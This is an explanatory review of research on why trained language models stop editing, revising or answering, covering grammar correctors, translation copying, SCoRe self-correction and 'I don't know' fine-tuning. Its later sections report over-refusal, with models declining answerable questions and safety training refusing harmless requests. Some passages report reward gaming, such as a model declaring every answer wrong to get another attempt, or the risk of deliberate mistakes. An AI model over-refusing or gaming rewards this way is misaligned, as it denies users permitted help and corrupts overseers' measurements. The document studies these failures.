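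These differences are small, and each version was trained only once. They are still the most direct evidence here that training a model to copy text can make it do nothing, because the two versions differed only in whether copied tokens counted in the loss.

The result seems to conflict with that of Shen and colleagues, whose corrector got worse when they left copied tokens out of the loss. The likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues still had a loss on masked tokens, so their model could learn from context what correct code looks like. Shen and colleagues removed correct tokens from the loss without replacing them.

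Sometimes a model leaves an error unchanged because of the rule for making edits, not because of what it has learned. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA2.1, a later diffusion model, can replace visible tokens directly and is trained on masked, wrong and correct tokens. In an example from *Targeted Remasking* (2026), a small version of the model received the sentence "He felt very purple." It gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002 but kept the word because no single replacement was probable enough to trigger an edit. "Sad" had a probability of 0.12 and "happy" 0.11. Judging by the output alone, a reader would have thought the model had missed the error. Masking the word and predicting it again fixed the sentence.

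### A copying task that didn't stop the model editing

Zhao and colleagues gave their grammar corrector a separate mechanism for copying. The probability of each next word w is a blend of two distributions:

P(w) = (1 − α) × P_generate(w) + α × P_copy(w)

The copying distribution covers only words in the source sentence. The model recalculates the weight α, between 0 and 1, for every word. A low α doesn't rule out copying, since the generating part can also produce a word from the source.

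Making copying easier did not make the model more passive. Excluding words missing from its vocabulary, the model's recall on CoNLL-2014 rose from 30.6% to 33.2%, and its precision hardly changed.

Zhao and colleagues then added a task meant to increase copying when a sentence looked entirely correct. They trained the model on equal numbers of correct sentences and edited pairs. For the correct sentences, they cut the generating part off from the source, so the model had to rely mainly on its copying part. Average α rose from 0.44 to 0.81 on correct sentences and from 0.45 to 0.57 on flawed ones. The model copied more in both cases, but a general preference for copying would not explain why α rose so much more on correct sentences.

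Recall didn't suffer either. The model trained with the copying task and a second task, labelling each word as right or wrong, made 40.6% of the reference corrections on CoNLL-2014, compared with 33.2% for the plain copying model and 37.0% for a version with extra pre-training. Since Zhao and colleagues reported the two added tasks together, it isn't clear how much the copying task contributed, but there is no sign that training on data in which half the sentences were already correct made the model correct fewer errors.

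The weakness of this experiment is how Zhao and colleagues measured α. They took 500 correct sentences from Wikipedia and 500 flawed ones from a test set of learners' essays. The two groups differ in style and subject as well as grammar, so a model that only recognised encyclopedic prose could have produced the same gap. Such a model could still have done well on CoNLL-2014, which also consists of learners' writing. Measuring α on corrected versions of the same essays would have shown whether the gap came from grammar or from style and subject.

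### Untranslated sentences

In machine translation, copying is almost always a mistake, but training data collected from the web often includes pairs in which the "translation" is a copy of the source sentence. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) measured the damage by adding such pairs to clean German–English data. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also trained an older statistical system, which builds translations from a table of phrases.

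| Copied pairs added, relative to clean data | Share of all training data | BLEU, neural system | BLEU, statistical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 3.2 | 23.4 |
| 100% | 50% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

When copied pairs made up a sixth of the training data, 60% of the neural system's outputs were exact copies of the German. The statistical system copied at most one test sentence.

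Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, traced much of this excess to decoding. They found that 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two widely used training sets were full or partial copies. A model trained on one of these sets gave the first word of a copy a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in the data. But once it had copied about three words, it was almost certain to continue, so the complete copy was nearly as probable as its first word.

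Each point where a translator could have chosen another wording lowers the probability of any one translation. One short sentence, about a president cutting off a speaker, appeared almost 800 times in the training data with 36 different translations. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that a copy of the input can therefore be the most probable output, even for a model that fits its training data perfectly. Suppose 1% of the training pairs are copies and a sentence has more than 100 equally good translations. The translations share the remaining 99%, so each has a probability below 1% and the copy is more probable than any of them.

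Whether the system finds that output depends on how widely it searches. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step, and a wide beam is more likely to keep one that starts with an improbable copied word. In the experiments by Ott and colleagues, when copies made up 1% of the training data, the score fell by 3.3 BLEU points with a beam of 20. With 10% copies, it fell by more than half at every setting except greedy decoding. When they sampled outputs at random instead, full and partial copies together appeared about as often as in the training data, which shows that the model had learned the right frequency and the search for the most probable output exaggerated it.

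This excess can therefore be reduced without retraining. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that copies did less harm when the system chose the candidate most similar to the model's other candidates, since a copy resembles few of them. Ott and colleagues gained 0.5 BLEU over the original system by both filtering the training data and rejecting outputs that shared at least half their words with the source.

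The parallel between translation and text correction is limited, because an unchanged pair is right when the original sentence is correct. The closest equivalent of an untranslated sentence is a flawed sentence that an annotator overlooked. Splitting probability among many good answers should also matter less for an error like "Alice have a cat", which has only one or two natural corrections. It could matter a lot for a clumsy paragraph that an editor might rewrite in hundreds of ways, because each rewrite may then be less likely than the unchanged paragraph.

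### Can the model tell when to copy?

Copied pairs with English on both sides did almost no harm to Khayrallah and Koehn's system. Even when there were as many of these pairs as clean ones, BLEU fell only from 27.2 to 26.9. The model could use the language of the input to determine when to copy. The harmful pairs copied German sentences that also appeared in the clean data with their translations, so the model could not determine from the input whether to copy or translate.

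Pairs that translated German into French had a similarly limited effect. When they made up half the data, only 6.7% of the system's outputs were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn think this was because the French pairs covered different subjects from the test sentences. *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) also reports that copied text was most useful when the researchers marked it as copied.

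A proofreading model can therefore learn to copy correct sentences and edit flawed ones if it can tell them apart and its training rewards it for doing so. The BERT model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned made little use of the helpful evidence in the context until masking made the context necessary, because memorising corrections had been enough to fit the training data well.

Developers can take the unchanged pairs from the same kind of writing as the flawed sentences, so that a proofreading model doesn't rely on a surface cue such as an encyclopedic style. Checking those pairs for errors that annotators missed also helps.

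## Why did examples of correct answers stop models revising their mistakes?

When a model checks its own solution to a maths problem, the no-op is to repeat its answer. Developers can teach this with examples in which a correct answer stays correct, much as they train proofreading models on unchanged pairs. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Adding such examples to one of their two training methods stopped the model from fixing any of its mistakes.

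### Two attempts at each problem

In the test, the model solves a problem from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. It is then told that there might be an error in the solution, and that it should correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution. The instruction is the same after right and wrong answers, so the model has to work out which kind it has given.

A problem counts as fixed if the model's first answer is wrong and its second is right, and as spoiled if the reverse happens. The net gain from the second attempt is the share of all 500 test problems that were fixed minus the share that were spoiled. Before any extra training, the model fixed 23 problems and spoiled 79, so its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. It would have done better by always repeating its first answer, which gives a net gain of zero. This is the do-nothing baseline for the test.

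Kumar and colleagues tried two ways of fine-tuning the model to revise better. For STaR, they had it produce many two-attempt transcripts, kept those in which it corrected a wrong answer, and trained it on them, repeating the process three times. For Pair-SFT, they paired wrong solutions the model had written with correct ones, so the model had never actually made the revisions in these examples.

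In both datasets, the first answer is always wrong, so a model could fit them by changing every answer. The researchers therefore made a second version of each dataset that also contained correct-to-correct examples, in which both answers are right. They expected these to stop the model from replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

| Training data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Spoiled |
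|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct-to-correct examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with correct-to-correct examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

### One collapse and one partial trade

Pair-SFT fixed 27 problems and spoiled 18 without the extra examples, but fixed none and spoiled none with them, which matches the do-nothing baseline. This is collapse, because the model also stopped correcting the kinds of mistake it could correct before. Final accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since it rose from 54.2% to 55.0%. It rose because the model's first attempts had improved and it no longer spoiled any of them.

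The model may have changed some answers despite the zeros, since neither measure counts a wrong answer that becomes a different wrong answer. Still, Kumar and colleagues concluded that the added data had biased the model too strongly against changing its answer.

STaR's result was less extreme. The number of spoiled problems fell from 98 to 11, and the number of fixed ones from 27 to 13. If the model had skipped revisions at random, both numbers would have fallen by the same proportion. But spoiled answers fell by almost nine tenths and fixes by only about half, so the model was still more likely to hold back when its answer was right. A threshold shift could produce this pattern too, if the model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The model ended up two problems ahead of the do-nothing baseline.

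Kumar and colleagues don't report the mix ratio, which limits what a developer can learn from the experiment. The untrained model's results suggest how lopsided the data could become. On the test problems, it kept a right answer eight times as often as it fixed a wrong one (36.8% against 4.6%). A developer who trained on every transcript with a right final answer would have about eight correct-to-correct examples for each example of a fixed mistake. A model that learned those odds would need strong evidence of a mistake before it changed an answer. With a smaller share of correct-to-correct examples, Pair-SFT might have kept some of its fixes.

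These examples were not the only cause of passivity. Kumar and colleagues measured how much solutions changed between attempts by dividing the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other) by the combined length of the two solutions. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, but the fine-tuned models often made no edits. Even Pair-SFT without correct-to-correct examples had this problem to a lesser extent, although every one of its training examples replaced a wrong solution with a right one.

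The same thing happened in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to edit chatbot responses to general writing and coding tasks in line with written feedback. Every human edit in the training data changed the response, yet the trained model copied the original in "a substantial fraction" of cases. The researchers suspect that the token-level loss caused this, since human editors keep most of a response's opening tokens. To fix it, they built a second dataset of preference pairs, in which the preferred response is a good edit and the rejected one is either an unedited copy or an edit that ignored the feedback.

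### Training on mistakes the model no longer makes

Kumar and colleagues identified a second cause. The wrong answers in a fixed dataset come from the model before training, but at test time the model has to revise answers it gives after training. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model became better at correcting first attempts recorded from the original model, including on problems outside the training set, but substantially worse at correcting its own new attempts.

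The same gap appeared in an experiment on code. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second. Without Pair-SFT, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 56.7%.

This mismatch makes it safer to keep the first answer. Let r be the probability that the first answer is right, and s the probability that the model will find the right answer if it revises a wrong one. Suppose that revising a right answer always spoils it. Keeping the answer then succeeds with probability r, and revising succeeds with probability (1 − r) × s, so revising pays only if

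(1 − r) × s > r

If an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the model can repair 80% of its mistakes, revising gives a 48% chance of success and is the better choice. If the model can repair only 30% of its mistakes, that chance falls to 18%, and it should keep the answer even though it is probably wrong. The model may be just as good at spotting doubtful answers as before, but revising them is less likely to help.

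Supervised fine-tuning doesn't optimise this quantity directly, but reinforcement learning does if the reward depends on the second answer.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning also failed

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model writes new first attempts throughout training, so it always practises on its current mistakes. Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for a right answer at the second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases, even though the experiment included no examples meant to teach it to leave correct answers alone.

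The researchers explain that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by correcting its mistakes at the second attempt or by getting the answer right at the first attempt and repeating it. Once a model has learned to solve a training problem straight away, correction can't earn it any more reward on that problem. The difference between the two policies appears only on new problems, where more of the first answers are wrong and repeating them doesn't help.

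Their remedy, called SCoRe, has two stages. In Stage I, the model earns a reward for a right second answer but pays a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model:

reward for the second answer − β × KL divergence of the first attempts

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. Because the first attempts have to stay about as good as the original model's, nearly half of them remain wrong. The model can't increase its reward by improving them, so it has to learn to revise.

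Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. Fixing a wrong answer then earns 11 points, repeating a right one earns 1, staying wrong earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 10.

The bonus makes the second attempt count for much more in training, compared with both the first attempt and the penalty for drifting from the original model, but it doesn't encourage the model to take more risks. The formula equals 11 × r₂ − 10 × r₁, and r₁ is already settled when the model starts its second attempt. A better second answer is worth 11 times as much as before, whether the first was right or wrong, so the point at which revising becomes worthwhile doesn't change.

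The researchers credit the bonus only to the text of the second attempt. If the first attempt were credited too, the model could score higher by making a mistake on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11 points in total, while two right answers would earn only 2.

### How much did SCoRe gain?

After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.0% of the MATH problems right at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. It corrected 29 wrong answers and changed seven right answers to wrong ones. The untrained model's accuracy had fallen by 11.2 percentage points between attempts, so the change from first to second attempt improved by 15.6 points, the figure Kumar and colleagues report in their abstract. A model that always repeated its first answer would have gained 11.2 of those points by avoiding the drop. The remaining 4.4 points came from revising.

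SCoRe improved the revisions themselves. After training, the model fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from just under 10%, and changed 2% of its right ones to wrong ones, down from 30%. A shift in the model's threshold for revising would have moved both rates in the same direction, so it can't explain the result alone. On HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% accuracy on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second.

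Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of SCoRe | Net gain on MATH (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4.4 |
| Without the progress bonus | 2.6 |
| Without Stage I | 2.2 |
| With STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 2.2 |
| Without newly generated first attempts | 0.2 |

The last row is the best evidence that the mismatch matters, because the gain almost disappeared when the model did not practise on its own current mistakes. The other differences are small. The gap between 4.4 and 2.2 points is 11 problems out of 500, so the table is weak evidence of how much Stage I and the bonus each contribute.

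### Attempts to repeat the result

Google did not release its implementation of SCoRe, so Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, wrote their own and tested it on open models. They confirmed that the share of answers the model changed fell rapidly under ordinary reinforcement learning with two attempts. SCoRe slowed the decline but didn't clearly raise accuracy. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, final accuracy on MATH was 63.9% with SCoRe and 64.0% with the ordinary method. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with SCoRe, averaging 37.4% over four sets of problems, against 36.9% with the ordinary method.

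Ordinary training also produced a net gain of 1.9 points in the small model, even though the model rarely changed its answers by then. A low rate of change is therefore a warning sign of collapse but doesn't prove it, because a few well-chosen revisions can still help.

Small models can have trouble with Stage I. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the penalty on first attempts made training break down, with the reward falling to zero. It suggests this happened because small models are too poor at self-correction to begin with. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Kumar and colleagues successfully trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a three-attempt version of SCoRe. Its first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 16.8% to 23.0%, though the second attempt added only one more point.

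To learn to revise, a model also needs the underlying reasoning skill. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcement learning did not teach models that reasoned poorly in Korean to correct their mistakes in that language. In terms of the inequality above, s was too low for revising to be worthwhile.

### Deciding first, then revising

SCoRe requires a second solution every time, so the model can only indicate that its first answer was right by writing the whole solution out again. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the model first judges whether its answer is right, and writes a new solution only if it judges the answer wrong. Training rewards correct judgments as well as correct answers, so a model that approves everything loses reward for each wrong answer it approves. A model that just copies its first attempt doesn't lose reward in this way.

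This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's final accuracy to 65.2%, about a point more than SCoRe or the ordinary method. The effect on its verdicts was much larger. It recognised 65.8% of its wrong answers as wrong, up from 4.4% before training, and 91.2% of its right answers as right, up from 52.9%. Some of that improvement may come from learning the expected format, because the low starting figures for both kinds of answer suggest that the untrained model often failed to give a usable verdict.

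The model was much better at recognising mistakes than at repairing them. It got 37.8% of the problems wrong at first and correctly flagged mistakes on about a quarter of all problems. But the second attempt raised accuracy by only three points, and most of the flagged answers stayed wrong.

The verdict has to be rewarded separately from the revised solution that follows it. When Jiang and colleagues let the reward for the revised solution also count toward the verdict, the model learned to declare every answer wrong, because that always gave it another attempt. This is the opposite of the collapse in Pair-SFT, but both happened because the model could earn its reward without judging the answer.

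*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also used an explicit check, but began with supervised examples. Each example contains one to four attempts, with a check after every attempt, and ends once a check finds the answer correct. The failed attempts come from the model being trained, and harder problems get longer examples. For an easy problem, the example may contain only a correct answer and a check that confirms it, so it shows the answer being left alone and includes the reason. The loss ignores the failed attempts, so the model doesn't learn to produce them. A round of reinforcement learning follows the supervised training.

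Training with about 3,100 of these examples and the reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH from 51.0% to 81.6%. Self-correction can't account for all of that gain, since the same model reached 80.2% after fine-tuning on a similar number of long solutions written by a stronger model.

### Why artificial mistakes were not enough

Collecting a model's own mistakes throughout training takes a lot of resources, so inventing them would be easier. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with three small open models on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. In 80% of the training examples, the working was entirely correct. In the other 20%, the researchers inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They excluded the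 wrong steps from the loss.

The artificial errors were realistic. For multiplication, the researchers took 100 real errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial ones at the same point in the working. For every model, at least 95% of the real errors had an exact copy among the artificial ones.

Even so, the training transferred badly from artificial errors to natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of those that a model fine-tuned on correct working had made naturally. On multiplication, it still recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. When it announced a mistake but failed to correct it, it usually repeated the same wrong step. Overall accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication, and by about ten on Sudoku for two of the three models.

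The models had learned to correct artificial errors, but the skill did not carry over to their own mistakes. The 80% of examples in which nothing needed correcting do not explain this, because a general reluctance to correct would have lowered recognition of the artificial errors as well, and the models caught most of those. Giving the correction tokens up to twice their usual weight in the loss also made no significant difference for Qwen2.5 on multiplication.

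One possible explanation is that an artificial error appears at a random place where the model would normally have written something else, so the model can learn to react to how improbable the error is. A natural error is a step to which the model gave the highest probability, so this cue is missing from the mistakes it has to correct in its own work. The repeated mistakes fit this explanation, since the wrong step was apparently still the most probable one after the model had announced an error.

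Wu, Kapur and colleagues point out that models trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning often catch their own mistakes while solving a problem. Room to reason may also weaken the link between correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) examined models whose answers a user had challenged, and trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. When replies could run to 1,024 tokens, the probe was no better than the model's initial confidence at predicting which right answers it would abandon. If a single general tendency to change answers caused both, the probe should have done better.

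## Do refusals and "I don't know" examples teach a model when to decline?

The evidence that a flawed sentence needs editing is in the sentence itself, but a question about who wrote an eighteenth-century novel doesn't show whether a particular model knows the answer. A model learning when to say "I don't know" therefore has to judge its own knowledge, and its developer has to find out what the model knows before writing the training examples.

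To teach a model when to decline, developers usually ask it every question in a training set, keep the answers it gets right and replace the rest with "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model on these examples. Models trained this way decline most of the questions they can't answer, but also many that they can, especially when the questions look unlike the training data. Safety training can similarly make models refuse some harmless requests that contain alarming words.

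### Finding out what a model knows

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked a model each question once and compared its answer with the correct one. Their main method keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" if the model got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it didn't. The trained model gives an answer and then its confidence, so a developer can decide later how much confidence to require. They also tried replacing the answers the model got wrong with phrases such as "It is not known". Later papers, including *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), often call this second version R-Tuning.

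A model can answer correctly by luck, so one attempt is a noisy test of what it knows. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 Meta model, for each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They treated a question as known only if all ten answers were right, and used one of those answers as the training target. For every other question, the target was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

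By this standard, known questions made up 45% of the test set. After fine-tuning, the model declined 84% of the unknown questions but also 43% of the known ones. It had partly learned to distinguish the two, since it declined unknown questions about twice as often and 83% of the answers it still gave were correct, but it answered far fewer questions overall.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite this experiment as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%, with a similar fall from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that the model had not trained on. The starting figures count only the questions that the model got right ten times out of ten, so its ordinary accuracy was higher. When Zhu and colleagues tested the same model, it answered 54.0% of the TriviaQA questions and 29.3% of Natural Questions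 correctly. The drop in correct answers was therefore probably larger than the quoted figures, although some of the lost answers were lucky guesses that the training was meant to remove.

Some of the loss appeared even without fine-tuning. When Cheng and colleagues told the original model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it answered 37.36% of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

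The labels also have to match the model's own knowledge. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on labels that described what a different model, Baichuan2-7B, knew. Llama then declined almost everything, including 97% of the questions it didn't know the answer to and 81% of those it did. Baichuan's dataset also contained more "I don't know" examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from their number and how much from the mismatched labels.

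With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out questions wrongly declined many questions it knew the answers to, so Cheng and colleagues used the final checkpoint instead. They suspected that the model's earlier chat training had caused the over-refusal. Greedy decoding could also cause it, because a model that can't tell which of a group of similar questions it knows will decline all of them if most are labeled "I don't know".

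### What happens with unfamiliar questions?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their models declined questions that have no answer, such as how long a "Leogoteo", an animal that doesn't exist, typically lives in the wild. The models trained with replaced answers declined at least 97% of these questions. A model that declined everything would have scored 100%, so this result shows little about whether the models can tell which questions to decline. Their results on answerable questions are more useful for judging that.

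One of their datasets, ParaRel, asks for facts such as a person's citizenship or native language. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about half of the subject areas and tested it on all of them. Judging by their figures, in the areas used for fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model declined 16% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. In the other areas, it declined 49%. The original model's accuracy was similar in both, at 38% and 34%, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. The difference fits the tendency of neural networks to revert to their best constant answer on unfamiliar input.

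A high rate of declining can be appropriate. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, a 3-billion-parameter model attempted only 5.8% of the questions after the training and got 22% of those right. The original model scored 21% on the full test. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model had almost no knowledge of the material, so it was right to decline most questions.

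The same excuse doesn't apply to a more recent case. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their own reinforcement-learning method with the replacement version of R-Tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions and tested it on four sets of questions. The last two columns of the table leave out questions the model declined.

| Test set | Correct before training | Declined after training | Accuracy on attempted questions, before | Accuracy on attempted questions, after |
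|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7% | 56.8% | 41% | 57% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 35.9% | 73% | 86% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8% | 65.6% | 56% | 81% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 81.7% | 87.8% | 82% | 84% |

Before training, the model scored higher on ARC-Challenge than on any other set, yet after training it declined a larger share of ARC-Challenge questions than of any other set's. Its accuracy on the few it still attempted hardly rose, so it wasn't attempting mainly the questions it could answer correctly. On the other three sets, accuracy on attempted questions rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, so the model was better than chance at declining questions it would have got wrong.

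The likely reason is that ARC-Challenge is multiple-choice, while the other three sets, including the one used for training, ask open questions. Zhu and colleagues trained a similar model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Although four fifths of its training examples had "I don't know" as the target, it declined only 4% of ARC-Challenge, and its correct answers fell from 80.6% to 79.4%. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including their prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. The effect also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, which Gao and colleagues trained on the same open questions, declined 45% of ARC-Challenge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 89% to 96%.

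A developer who tests such a model only on questions like those in the training data could easily miss this. On Natural Questions, the Llama model lost many correct answers, but the tradeoff seems understandable because its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4% of the total. On ARC-Challenge, its correct answers fell by 71 percentage points, while its wrong answers fell by only 16.

### Why do the labels conflict?

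Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the training data. In a static conflict, similar questions have opposite labels. Suppose a model correctly names Jane Austen as the author of *Emma* but can't name Frances Burney as the author of *Evelina*. The training data then pairs the *Emma* question with its answer and the *Evelina* question with "I don't know", although both ask who wrote an old English novel named after its heroine. If the model represents the two questions in almost the same way, training it to give both responses will be hard, and it may decline both questions.

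To measure this, Zhu and colleagues compare the model's internal representations of the questions. For each question relabelled "I don't know", they find the most similar question whose answer they kept, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. They then calculate the conflict rate for similar samples (CRSS):

CRSS = relabelled questions with a match above the similarity threshold / all relabelled questions

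If 300 of 1,000 relabelled questions have a match above the threshold, the CRSS is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.97, they found substantial conflict in several combinations of model and dataset. Adding more kept answers can raise the CRSS but never lower it, because each one is another possible match, so it is best used to compare datasets of the same size.

Opposite labels on similar questions can be correct. If a model can name the author of *Emma* but not of *Evelina*, the developer wants it to answer the first question and decline the second. Such labels cause trouble when nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't.

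A dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while its labels stay the same. Suppose the model can't name the author of *Evelina* at first, but fine-tuning on other short factual answers makes it better at recalling authors. It could now answer, but its label for that question is still a refusal.

Zhu and colleagues looked for such changes by briefly fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, which they call rehearsal training. On MMLU, 69% of the questions that started with a correctness below 0.5 improved. Correctness there was the probability the model gave to the right option, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counted as an improvement even though the model would still answer wrong. On TriviaQA, correctness was the share of ten sampled answers that were right, so a question had to gain at least one correct answer to count.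 Only 12% to 23% did, depending on how many examples the rehearsal used. Dynamic conflict therefore seems real but much less common than the 69% suggests.

### Choosing which answers to replace

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, selects training examples more carefully. It deals with dynamic conflict by leaving out questions that the model got wrong at first but improved on during rehearsal. To reduce static conflict, it also considers the model's certainty. For open questions, certainty is measured by how similar the model's ten sampled answers are to each other, and for multiple-choice questions, by how strongly its probability is concentrated on a few options.

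CRaFT keeps the correct answers the model was most certain of and replaces the wrong answers it was least certain of with refusals. It drops the other questions, including many that the model answered confidently but incorrectly, so the model sees fewer examples of declining when it is confident and wrong.

Zhu and colleagues argue mathematically that certainty changes smoothly with the model's internal representation of a question, while correctness can jump. The argument doesn't work for their multiple-choice measure, because the probability of the right option also changes smoothly. A simpler reason to prefer certainty is that it depends only on the model, while correctness depends on the answer key, which the model has no access to. This makes it easier for the model to learn to decline when it is unsure than to learn to decline when it is wrong.

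The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages of all questions. In every row except the first, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

| Version | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | MMLU: declined | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
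| Untrained, prompt allowing "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
| Plain recipe | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a way to reduce over-refusal, but it made the model decline more often than the plain recipe did, both here and in five of their six other comparisons. The model trained with CRaFT gave fewer correct answers in seven of the eight comparisons, but it also gave fewer wrong answers in seven of the eight. The largest drop in wrong answers was the 12 percentage points on MMLU in the table, and the others were about two to five points.

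Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake does. Zhu and colleagues use a score that simplifies to

score = share right − (initial share right / initial share wrong) × share wrong

The untrained model scores zero, and so does a model that declines everything or declines at random. Zero is a sensible baseline because a model can beat it only by choosing which questions to decline. On MMLU, the untrained model gave about two right answers for every wrong one, so each mistake cancels two right answers. CRaFT scores 34.0 and the plain recipe 20.4. If each mistake cancelled only one right answer, the scores would be nearly equal, at 43.7 and 42.3.

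Comparing CRaFT with the second row gives better evidence of learned judgment. On MMLU, CRaFT declined about as often as the untrained model with the same kind of prompt, but it gave more right answers and many fewer wrong ones. A shift in the threshold for declining can't produce both improvements. On TriviaQA, the fine-tuned models gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers, so they may only have become more cautious.

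The second row also shows that "I don't know" examples don't always make a model decline more. On MMLU, the plain recipe reduced the share of declined questions from 33.0% to 14.5%, even though four out of five examples had "I don't know" as the target. The untrained model seems to have overused the option in the prompt, and training on examples of both kinds partly corrected that.

Some of the damage on TriviaQA came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the "I don't know" examples. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA without replacing any answers, its correct answers still fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, although it declined only 7% of the questions.

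### When declining depends on an instruction

Zhu and colleagues used a prompt that allowed the model to say "I don't know" in both training and testing, so their results don't show whether it would decline without that permission. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Half of their training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the other half didn't. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

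This is surprising because the model had also trained on prompts without the instruction. It had apparently learned to decline when a prompt mentioned declining, rather than when a question had no answer. The instruction was a surface cue, like the "Unknown" option that leads some models to abstain from questions they can answer.

However, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which may explain the result. If a model never says "I don't know" without the instruction, it never gets a reward for doing so, and training can't reinforce it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because the developer writes the reply. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their model on questions without such an instruction, and it learned to decline anyway. A supervised model could still learn to rely on the instruction if it appeared mainly in the examples where the right reply was "I don't know".

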